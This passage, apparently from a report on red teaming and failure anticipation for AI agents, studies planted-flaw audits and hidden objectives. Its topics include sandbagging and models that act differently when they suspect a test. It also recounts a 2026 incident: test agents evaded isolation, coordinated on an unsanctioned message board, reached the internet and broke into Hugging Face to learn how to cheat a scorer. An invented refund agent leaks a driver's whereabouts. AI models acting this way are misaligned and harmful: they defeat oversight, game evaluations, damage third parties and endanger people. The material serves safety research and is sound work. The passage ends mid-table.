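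Some failures need far fewer repeats. If a late confirmation makes the payment system pay twice, it will probably do so every time, so a handful of runs will reveal it. A failure rate means little for fraud, because a fraudster who fails 500 times can try again and then tell others what worked. For fraud, the shop could instead set the stopping rule in hours of effort. It could then report that two experienced testers failed to get an undeserved refund in three days, which is less misleading than a percentage.

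### A coverage table for the refund agent

Each test covers one condition, so the shop needs to choose many. In 2024 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published STAR, a method that gives each tester a specific assignment. The assignment combines elements such as the rule the tester tries to make the model break, the group of people the harm would affect and the kind of conversation. They reported that this improved coverage of the risks they wanted to test without costing more, but they compared it with earlier exercises that used different testers and models. Recall also depends on failures missing from the list of risks, so covering the list well doesn't guarantee high recall.

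The shop can build a small version. In the table below, the rows are harms and the columns are customer types. The team plans 40 conversations per cell, half of them on an ordinary day and half while the courier's tracking service is down. The invented results give the number of failures out of the number of conversations.

| | Honest, writes in English | Honest, writes in Spanish | Honest, blind | Dishonest |
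|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when it shouldn't | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Refuses a valid claim | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 9 of 40 | – |
| Makes an unauthorised promise | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | not run | 5 of 40 |
| Reveals another customer's details | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | not run | 1 of 40 |

Without the table, the team might report 29 failures in 520 conversations, or 5.6%. That overall rate would hide the fact that the agent refused valid claims from blind customers nine times as often as those from sighted customers writing in English. If the agent treated the two groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. For the Spanish speakers, that probability is about 11%, so the shop should run more conversations before it draws a conclusion. With this many cells to compare, a few differences will look striking by chance. The table also shows that nobody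 has checked what the agent promises or reveals to blind customers.

Suppose the shop gives an experienced tester two hours with the agent and no table. She plays a customer furious about a lost parcel and, out of curiosity, asks whose fault it was. The agent gives her the driver's full name and suggests she complain about him. She then asks when he will next be on her street, and the agent tells her.

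None of the 520 planned conversations would have revealed this, because the customers in them asked only about refunds and the table has no row for harm to couriers. The tester found it by following up a surprising answer, which a colleague with 40 conversations to finish by lunchtime has a good reason not to do. Once the team knows about the failure, it can add a row and find out how often the agent reveals drivers' details and to whom.

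Microsoft's red team described a similar mix in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team advised testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. It used automation to cover more ground but considered human judgment essential. The report draws on unusually broad experience, but it can't show whether structured or open-ended testing finds more failures, because Microsoft did not have two teams test the same products in different ways.

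### How much the instructions matter

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that red teaming began as an exercise in adversarial thinking, not a technical protocol. Many AI companies now cite red teaming as evidence of safety, and that use requires more consistency. In a 2024 survey, Michael Feffer and colleagues argued that red teaming lacked structure and common standards, and proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise.

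Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much one of those choices matters. They first reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods. Some instructions were a single sentence, while others exceeded five hundred words. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm could differ in almost every other way.

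The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three areas of risk, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The same attacking model followed every set against five target models, making 22,500 attacks, and another model judged whether each attack had produced harmful content.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
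|---|---|
| Names a broad area of risk | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type of risk | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |

More specific instructions did not reliably help. For physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more precise. Psychological harm was the only area where naming one specific harm worked better than naming the broad area. The choice of risk area changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model, at 1.31. A red team may therefore report few failures partly because of its instructions, and readers can't judge this without seeing them.

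The results are less certain for examples and definitions than for specificity. Each was in either every version of a template or none, so the comparison is between five templates that also differed in other ways. If definitions do hold attackers back, the shop could give its definition of a promise only to the employees who score the conversations. That would take no extra work, but nobody has tested it on people, because a language model made all of the attacks.

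Success rates also don't measure how many different failures an exercise found. A thousand attacks with 217 successes may have exposed 217 different weaknesses or the same one 217 times. Examples in particular could raise the success rate without improving recall, by encouraging attackers to repeat what they have just read.

### Planting failures to measure recall

There is no complete list of real failures, so planted-failure tests use deliberately added flaws instead. One team gives a model a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The share of planted flaws that the second team finds is its recall for flaws of that kind.

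Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this type in 2025. They trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the scoring system that developers use to train such models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

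The teams chose their own approaches, so the exercise measured what capable people can do without a set procedure. But it tested only four teams on one flaw. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Later versions increased the number of flaws or replaced the human teams with software. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated red-teaming agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This was an easy test because the saboteurs had not been taught to hide what they were doing.

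In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a much harder auditing game. Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities during a test. One team at the UK's AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability under certain conditions, and the other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 hours, the team looking for the sandbagging models had flagged one of the two, along with all three harmless models, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 25%. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

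This result is informative because some of the models were harmless. If every model in a test has a flaw, a team that flags everything will get a perfect score. The shop would likewise reward testers who flag everything if it judged them only by how many planted flaws they found.

Liu and Yang (2026) show in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* how much recall and precision can differ. They took eight statistical models that predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. In some copies, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited every version three times. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

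The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%) without a set search procedure. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. But of the language model's 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. The language model also listed more problems in the clean models (an average of 17.3 per audit) than in the flawed ones (10.0).

Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count under the rules the researchers had set beforehand. In 15% of all checkable reports, the researchers couldn't find what was described at all. A team that hasn't decided how large a problem must be to count as a failure could spend weeks on reports like these. The language model put the planted flaw first in almost every list that included it, so reading from the top would have saved much of that time.

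The script's writers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, which makes its perfect score less impressive. It would probably have missed a fourth kind. The language model's instructions named the same three kinds, so the study can't show whether a freer search would have been better at finding an unexpected one. The study also used models that turn 25 facts about a patient into a number, which are much easier to search than an agent that holds conversations.

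### What a fixed list steers testers away from

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about surprises. The researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or deferring to them even when they are wrong. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent, running on the older Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

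The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that had already tested each model on a fixed list of 106 scenarios.

The overall difference is small, but the two versions were good at finding different things. Each behaviour was the target of 64 audits:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by chatting only | Found with the transcripts |
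|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

The transcripts drew attention to deference, which can take a long conversation to notice. But agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Most of the scenarios on Petri's list are about high-stakes sabotage, and its designers didn't intend the list to cover everything. The extra information made the agents less likely to look elsewhere.

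This experiment tested a software agent that read the results of a list, not people who worked through one. People may be better at remembering that a list is incomplete, although the mechanics who judged the shortened fault trees were not. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend standard lists of AI risks to reduce blind spots but warn that such lists can look more complete than they are. They also note that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to where and how people will use it. The case of the shop's driver would get less attention under such frameworks, because repeating a name from a delivery record takes no special ability.

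Another kind of structure did help in *AuditBench*. Working alone, the agent did no better with several special techniques for drawing out a model's behaviour than by chatting (34.5% to 35.0%). When a second language model wrote a wide variety of inputs for the same techniques, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Requiring testers to try more varied things may therefore help more than specifying what to try. The gains came mostly from models trained on descriptions of their behaviour, and on the hardest models no tool beat chatting by more than about two percentage points.

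The shop can check its coverage table the same way as its hazard table, by letting some testers work for a day before they see it.

### A comparison that disappeared when repeated

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, directly compared structured and unstructured searches, though for code review rather than red teaming. A quality-assurance engineer first recorded eight defects in five documents from software that controls what AI agents may do. A language model then reviewed the documents in two ways. In the structured review, it examined design, security, contracts with other software and ease of maintenance in turn, then challenged its own findings. In the unstructured review, it was asked only to find all the design and security defects.

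The structured review fully found 2 of the 8 defects and the unstructured review none. This is weak evidence that structure helps. If the two full finds had fallen at random among the sixteen chances (eight defects in each review), both would have been in the structured review 23% of the time.

The design had other problems. The model did both reviews in the same session, with the structured one first, and the person grading them knew which was which. Kwon therefore repeated the comparison three times in separate sessions, with a grader that didn't know which review it was reading.

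| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, fully found | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Original run, at least partly found | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Repeat, fully found | 6 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Repeat, at least partly found | 11 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The structured review had led because it found two defects that the unstructured review missed: a safety check that could never run, and an error handler so broad that it hid real failures. In the repeat, the unstructured review found both, and the structured review did about as well as before. The unstructured review's original 0% was therefore probably bad luck.

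Kwon then registered a larger test in advance, with 184 runs and 16 known defects. This time the test compared very long structured instructions with a single-sentence instruction. When partial finds were counted, the structured review found 7.3 percentage points fewer defects (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.6 fewer). When only full finds were counted, it found 6.3 points fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a more capable model instead of a smaller one raised full finds by 16.7 points. Because the test changed both the length and the structure of the instructions, the structured version may have done worse because of its length, not its structure.

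The engineer had noticed that one document broke off in the middle, had inconsistent formatting and contained placeholders instead of working commands. The structured and unstructured reviews both missed all three defects, in the original run and in every repeat on those documents. Adding a person with a different background may improve a search more than changing the instructions.

Severity ratings were as unreliable as the first comparison. The original reviews gave seven findings the most serious grade, but none kept that grade when other graders, including models from three companies, assessed them without the original labels. The shop should expect similar disagreement if it adds a severity column to its coverage table.

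A team that wants to compare its own testers needs enough planted flaws to detect a difference between them. Suppose that testers with a table find 60% of planted flaws and testers without one find 40%. If an attempt is one tester looking for one flaw, the team would need about 97 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Attempts by many testers to find the same few flaws provide less information than the same number of attempts spread over more flaws. In the stroke study, the three audits of each flawed model always agreed, so the 72 audits provided only as much information as 24.

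The shop can plant flaws more easily than an AI company can because much of the refund agent consists of ordinary files and settings. An engineer could leave last year's returns policy in one copy, raise the payment limit in another and change nothing in a third. Finding most of these flaws would not show that the testers can find an unwanted habit the model picked up in training. Researchers face the same uncertainty when they plant behaviours in models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that emerge on their own, while Taylor and colleagues suggest that deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to catch than accidental sandbagging.

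### When the agent suspects a test

All of these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as it will with real customers. That is doubtful, because models increasingly treat their inputs as a possible test. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently as a result. The same possibility came up when the shop tried to explain its $340 refund.

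Even modest suspicion of being tested can make the shop's stopping rule unreliable. Suppose the agent makes unauthorised promises to 2% of real customers who claim more than $200, but never makes one when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in three-quarters of the shop's test conversations. Its failure rate in testing will then be 0.5%. An agent that failed in 2% of tests would get through 299 conversations without a promise only about once in 400 attempts. At 0.5%, the agent will do so 22% of the time, and the shop will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 1%.

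Running more conversations of the same kind won't fix this, because the agent will be suspicious in those as well. A coverage table may make it worse if it leads testers to write neat, similar messages about imaginary orders. An open session with a real person who wanders off the subject might look more like ordinary business to the agent, though nobody has compared the two approaches.

The shop could check the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts for signs that it suspects a test, although an agent can have this suspicion without writing it down. This check may also become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release model tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

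Varying how realistic the tests are would be more useful. The team could run half of the conversations in a cell with invented orders and half with copies of past claims, after removing customers' personal details. If the agent makes promises in 1 of 150 conversations about invented orders and 6 of 150 about copied claims, the lower figure may be partly a product of the test, and the shop should plan around the higher one. Equal figures would be weaker evidence, since the agent might have recognized both kinds of conversation as tests.

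## Independent judgments, pooling and estimating what was missed

Members of a premortem team imagine a failure and write their ideas separately before they talk, and then somebody merges their lists. An organisation could have people write separately and merge their lists without a premortem, a guide word or a diagram. Experiments going back to the 1950s suggest that both steps matter a great deal, so they may account for some of the gains that people credit to structured methods.

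### Four people in a room and four people apart

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, told groups to aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, build on each other's suggestions and hold back criticism. He claimed that under these rules the average person would think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

To test this fairly, researchers compare four people who talk together with four others who work separately, then merge the separate lists and delete duplicates. Psychologists call the people who work separately a nominal group, because they are a group in name only. In the earliest such test, in 1958, nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as groups that talked together. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, which all used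 pairs, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments. In one, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess them individually, and others as a group of four.

| Average per four people | Talking together | Working separately |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, individual assessment | 32 | 84 |
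| Different ideas, group assessment | 24 | 65 |
| Good ideas, individual assessment | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Good ideas, group assessment | 2.0 | 5.7 |

The boys who worked apart produced about 2.6 times as many ideas as those who worked together. Whether they worked apart or together accounted for 83% of the variation in output, and the type of assessment accounted for 8%. Average quality hardly differed, so those who worked apart had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas. Each figure comes from only three groups, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But a later review, *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, also reports that groups of four produce only about half as many ideas as four people working alone.

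These studies counted suggestions, and nobody checked whether any would have worked.

### Why talking costs ideas

One possible reason is that people make less effort when their work is counted only as part of a group total. The schoolboys' results suggest this matters only a little, since the gap remained when the boys were assessed individually.

Fear of evaluation may also help explain why groups produce fewer ideas than people working apart, and it is close to the usual explanation of why premortems work. Diehl and Stroebe found that this fear reduces output. Students working alone on how to improve life in the suburbs produced 63 ideas on average, but only 31 if they believed that judges were listening behind a mirror. In a further experiment, though, people working apart under the threat of evaluation still produced far more ideas than groups that faced no such threat (72 per four people,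 compared with 44). Without the threat, people working apart produced 92.

The third explanation is production blocking, meaning that only one person in a group can speak at a time. To isolate it, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and lights that showed when someone else was talking.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Group around a table | 56 |
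| Separate rooms, wait for silence, hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, wait for silence, cannot hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms with lights, speak at any time | 103 |
| Separate rooms without lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut output by about half even when students couldn't hear one another, so distraction and fear of the other students can't explain the loss. The groups didn't run out of time either, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which stops them from developing new ones. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of research, also identifies blocking as the major cause.

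If this carries over to premortems, the silent writing may help more than the permission to criticise. But fear of evaluation probably matters more in a company than it did in the laboratory, because an engineer who criticises the boss's launch plan has a career at stake and the students did not.

People also don't have to wait their turn if they all type into a shared document at once. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, concluded that typing together gives small groups no advantage over working apart, but clearly helps large ones. A reply, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, disputes the benefit even for groups of nine or more. With six people at the shop's premortem, separate lists would be acceptable on either view.

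Few tests of structured methods have accounted for any of this. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* cites production blocking and fear of evaluation as reasons to prefer structured methods, but its free-form control was also a team working in one room. The same was true of the free-form control in the torpedo trial of the premortem. Neither study shows whether a team using a structured method does better than the same number of people writing alone.

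### Delphi and IDEA

Two procedures make independence the main feature. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic version:

1. A facilitator asks the experts, separately and anonymously, which issues matter.
2. The facilitator merges the answers into a questionnaire, and each expert makes numerical estimates.
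3. The experts see a summary of everyone's estimates, usually the median and the range of the middle half. They can revise their own, and those outside the middle half may have to give reasons.
4. The facilitator repeats the third step until the answers stop changing much, then averages the last round.

Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. A fairer comparison is with a simple average of judgments from people who never interacted. Delphi was more accurate than that average in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They describe this advantage as smaller than the one over meetings. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group procedures.

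The feedback experts get between rounds seems to matter. In some studies, people who saw the panel's average improved no more than people who just made their estimates again. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some participants other people's reasons instead. These participants changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer.

However, the Delphi studies provide little evidence about finding failures, because they measured the accuracy of numerical estimates. Rowe and Wright note that experiments on Delphi invariably skip the open first round, in which experts say which issues matter. Most of the work of identifying hazards would happen in that round.

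IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer variant that lets people talk. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording without trying to agree. Afterwards each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. In the Zuma trial of ACH, combining analysts' separate answers also helped more than the structured technique did.

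IDEA is easiest to test on questions that reality soon answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, so that they could compare the estimates with what happened. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, IDEA has done well against prediction markets in early studies. (In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as its probability.)

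The horizon scan used IDEA in a way closer to hazard identification. Participants privately submitted issues that might become important, scored the merged list anonymously, discussed it and scored it again. The shop could do the same with failure modes. It should use the scores to decide what to test first, not to drop entries that only one person submitted.

### Asking experts about AI risk

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used both procedures on AI, mostly to rate dangers that were already on a list. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. They told cybersecurity experts to assume that the group would succeed 25% of the time without a model. For each of five hacking exercises in turn, the experts then estimated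 the group's chances if that exercise was the hardest its model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

Discussion seems to have cleared up at least one misunderstanding. On the easiest exercise, one expert started at 75% and ended at 30%, close to everyone else. But the experts had split into two groups to talk, and on a harder exercise discussion pushed the groups apart:

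| Average estimate, fourth exercise | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (three experts) | 52% | 58% |
| Group B (two experts) | 34% | 33% |

Group A had come to see the hardest exercises as close to real malware work, while Group B thought they were too tidy to reveal much about it. Once people have talked, their answers are no longer independent evidence. With five people left, the figures prove little, but they illustrate the risk that a company running only one group would get 58% or 33% and not learn that a second group might disagree.

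The experts also asked whether "can solve" means that a model solves an exercise once or consistently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared nine human experts with five simulated ones, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves, which could reflect genuine agreement or just the use of one model for all five.

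The largest exercise was a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed every round. The panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts were not proven forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

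The 24 risks came from an existing classification, so the study shows how experts rate known risks, not whether they would find new ones. The rating scale could also hide a risk. One of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covered. This risk received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant.

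### Estimating what everyone missed

Independent lists can also help estimate how many failures nobody found. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them and sees how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after a review.

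Suppose the fraud manager and an engineer separately list ways the refund agent could fail, and testers remove the false alarms. The manager has 12 real failures, the engineer has 10, and 6 are on both lists. The engineer found half of the manager's 12. If the engineer is equally good at finding the failures that the manager missed, the engineer's 10 are half of all the failures, so there are about 20. In general:

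Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real failures on the two lists, and m is the number on both. Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failures, which leaves about four that neither found.

With lists this short, one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. If five failures were on both lists, the estimated total would be 24, with seven still to find. If seven were on both, it would be 17, with two still to find. The team therefore has to decide carefully whether "pays twice" and "duplicate refund after a timeout" are the same failure.

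A bigger problem is that some failures are harder to see than others, and usually for everyone. Suppose the agent has 40 failures. Half are obvious, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The rest are obscure, perhaps side effects of the model's training, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding one. Even if the reviewers never speak, these are the results to expect:

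| | Obvious failures | Obscure failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On each reviewer's list | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| On both lists | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The formula gives an estimated total of 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25 failures. The reviewers have found 23 different failures, so they would conclude that they had missed two and that their joint recall was 92%. They have actually missed 17, and their joint recall is 58%.

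Failures that neither reviewer could find do not affect the estimate. If the agent had another hundred of them, both lists and their overlap would stay the same. When the reviewers have similar backgrounds, the estimate is probably a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but many failures may remain even when the estimate is low.

The estimate can also be too high. If the fraud manager looks only at payments and the engineer only at software, their lists will barely overlap, however complete each one is. Both should examine the whole system. They should also have different kinds of experience, so that one may easily spot problems the other would find obscure.

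People who use the same tool can miss the same things. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reports experiments in which people thought of uses for objects, some with Google's help and some without. The researchers pooled the answers of up to 40 people at a time. As the pools grew, those from people without Google came to contain more distinct uses than those from people with it, a pattern that held in all 20 analyses of one of the experiments. Similarly, if both of the shop's reviewers consult the same language model, their lists could overlap more, and the formula would then underestimate what they had both missed. Neither reviewer should use a chatbot until both lists are in.

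### When experts do well without a procedure

Unaided experts can forecast about as well as a prediction market. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalysed a study that credited a prediction market with better forecasts than traditional analysis. Five analysts had recorded their own forecasts before reading the reports. Their average error, measured as the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.194, and the market's was 0.188, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market's traders also had the advantages of choosing their own questions and getting clear feedback on their accuracy.

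Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were good. In a 2009 paper, they agreed that experts develop reliable intuition under two conditions. Their field must contain regular patterns, so that the same signs tend to precede the same results, and they must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback, so that they can learn those patterns.

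The shop's fraud manager meets both conditions when it comes to ordinary refund fraud. She sees hundreds of claims a month and often learns within weeks which were false. If she predicts that fraudsters will split their claims, the shop should test for that, whether or not a procedure produced the idea.

Her experience helps her much less in predicting what the agent will do after its supplier updates the model. Updates are few, each may change the model differently, and a harmful change may stay hidden for months. AI researchers have a milder version of this problem. A tester who tries to get past a model's safety training sees the result in seconds and can try again hundreds of times, so she may develop very good intuition about that task. But nobody has repeated experience of abilities that no earlier model had, and Murray and colleagues point out that some of the most serious AI risks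 have no precedent by definition.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, and recommends pooled judgments over any one person's. Pooling helps when people make different mistakes, but it can't supply the missing knowledge if nobody has had the chance to learn how a new AI ability fails.

### A fair control group

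A test of a structured method should therefore compare its results with the pooled lists of people who wrote separately. For a premortem, comparing three kinds of team would help distinguish the possible causes.

| Team | What it does | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Discusses what could go wrong | – |
| Separate writing | Writes alone about what could go wrong, then shares and merges the lists | The value of independence and pooling |
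| Premortem | Hears that the agent has failed, writes alone about why, then shares and merges the lists | The value of imagining failure |

Every team needs the same number of people, with similar experience, the same briefing and the same total working time. If six people spend 90 minutes each on the premortem, the other teams should also get nine person-hours. All teams should have the same access to language models, or none.

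For a hazard analysis, the last row would be a HAZOP or an STPA, and its time must include training and drawing the diagram. The control team may therefore have days to work. Its members should start by writing alone, but making them write for days would be unfair because people run out of ideas. In the schoolboys' sessions, more than 90% of the ideas had appeared within 12 minutes. The control team should be free to spend the remaining time as good engineers would, for example by reading complaints, talking to couriers or trying out the agent.

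Such a trial would need many teams. Suppose teams whose members write separately find ten real failures on average and premortem teams find twelve, with a standard deviation of three. Researchers would need about 36 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten of each, roughly the size of the torpedo trial, they could reliably detect only a gap of about four failures or more.

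No single company could run that many teams, but a group of companies could. Each would form two similar teams for its next product and randomly assign one to hold the premortem while the other team's members write separately. Comparing the teams within each company would also keep differences between products from obscuring the effect of the method.

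## From a list of hazards to a release decision

A trial of that kind would show which method produces the best list of failures. But a list can only prevent harm if someone tests the failures on it and acts on the results. In several AI incidents of 2026, people had described or even observed much of what went wrong weeks or years before the damage. In those cases, a rule for responding to warnings would probably have helped more than a better list.

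### Four stages at which anticipation can fail

In the table below, the shop's refund agent has told an angry customer when a courier driver will next be on her street. The shop could have failed to prevent this at any of four stages.

| Stage | What happened at the shop | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named the failure | No one had thought about harm to drivers. | A premortem or a consequence map |
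| Someone named it, but not the developer | The drivers' union had warned about chatbots in its newsletter. | Inviting a driver to the workshop |
| The developer named it but did not test for it | It was number 41 on a list of 60, and the testers got as far as 35. | Better ranking or more testing time |
| A test found it and nothing changed | A tester reported it on Tuesday, and the shop launched on Friday. | A rule, agreed in advance, about what stops a launch |

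Premortems, HAZOP and consequence mapping mainly help with failures that nobody has named, and are much less useful to a company that already has the tester's report. A single incident can also involve several failures, each at a different stage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The independent evaluator METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that 700 of them joined the attack.

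The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test whose agents are using an internal software server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
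| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, and they repair it. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data is affected. |
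| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the break-in. |

OpenAI had therefore observed the warning signs, and its main failure was at the last stage. In early July the company did revoke the agents' credentials, close the routes it knew about and limit what agents could request from the server. But those repairs fixed particular weaknesses, and the agents were still inclined to look for new ones. According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July response, although responders had traced the June alert to it eight days earlier.

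A premortem on 6 July might have exposed the gap if it had included the people who handled the June alert. A written rule would have been simpler. If OpenAI had decided in May to stop any run whose agents communicated through unapproved channels, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let this one continue.

Other parts of the incident belong to different stages. The hacking test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI already had the results that would have revealed this risk, and a key-assumptions check on "every task has a legitimate solution" would have required little more than counting the unsolved tasks.

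The agents' motive was much harder to foresee. Within hours, they had worked out a way to cheat on any task in the test. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

Nearly all the evidence about who knew what before the break-in comes from OpenAI. As Greenblatt explains, the outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Under their agreement with OpenAI, their review excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

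### Warnings on paper before July

Several documents from before the break-in describe parts of it.

| Document | What it described | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
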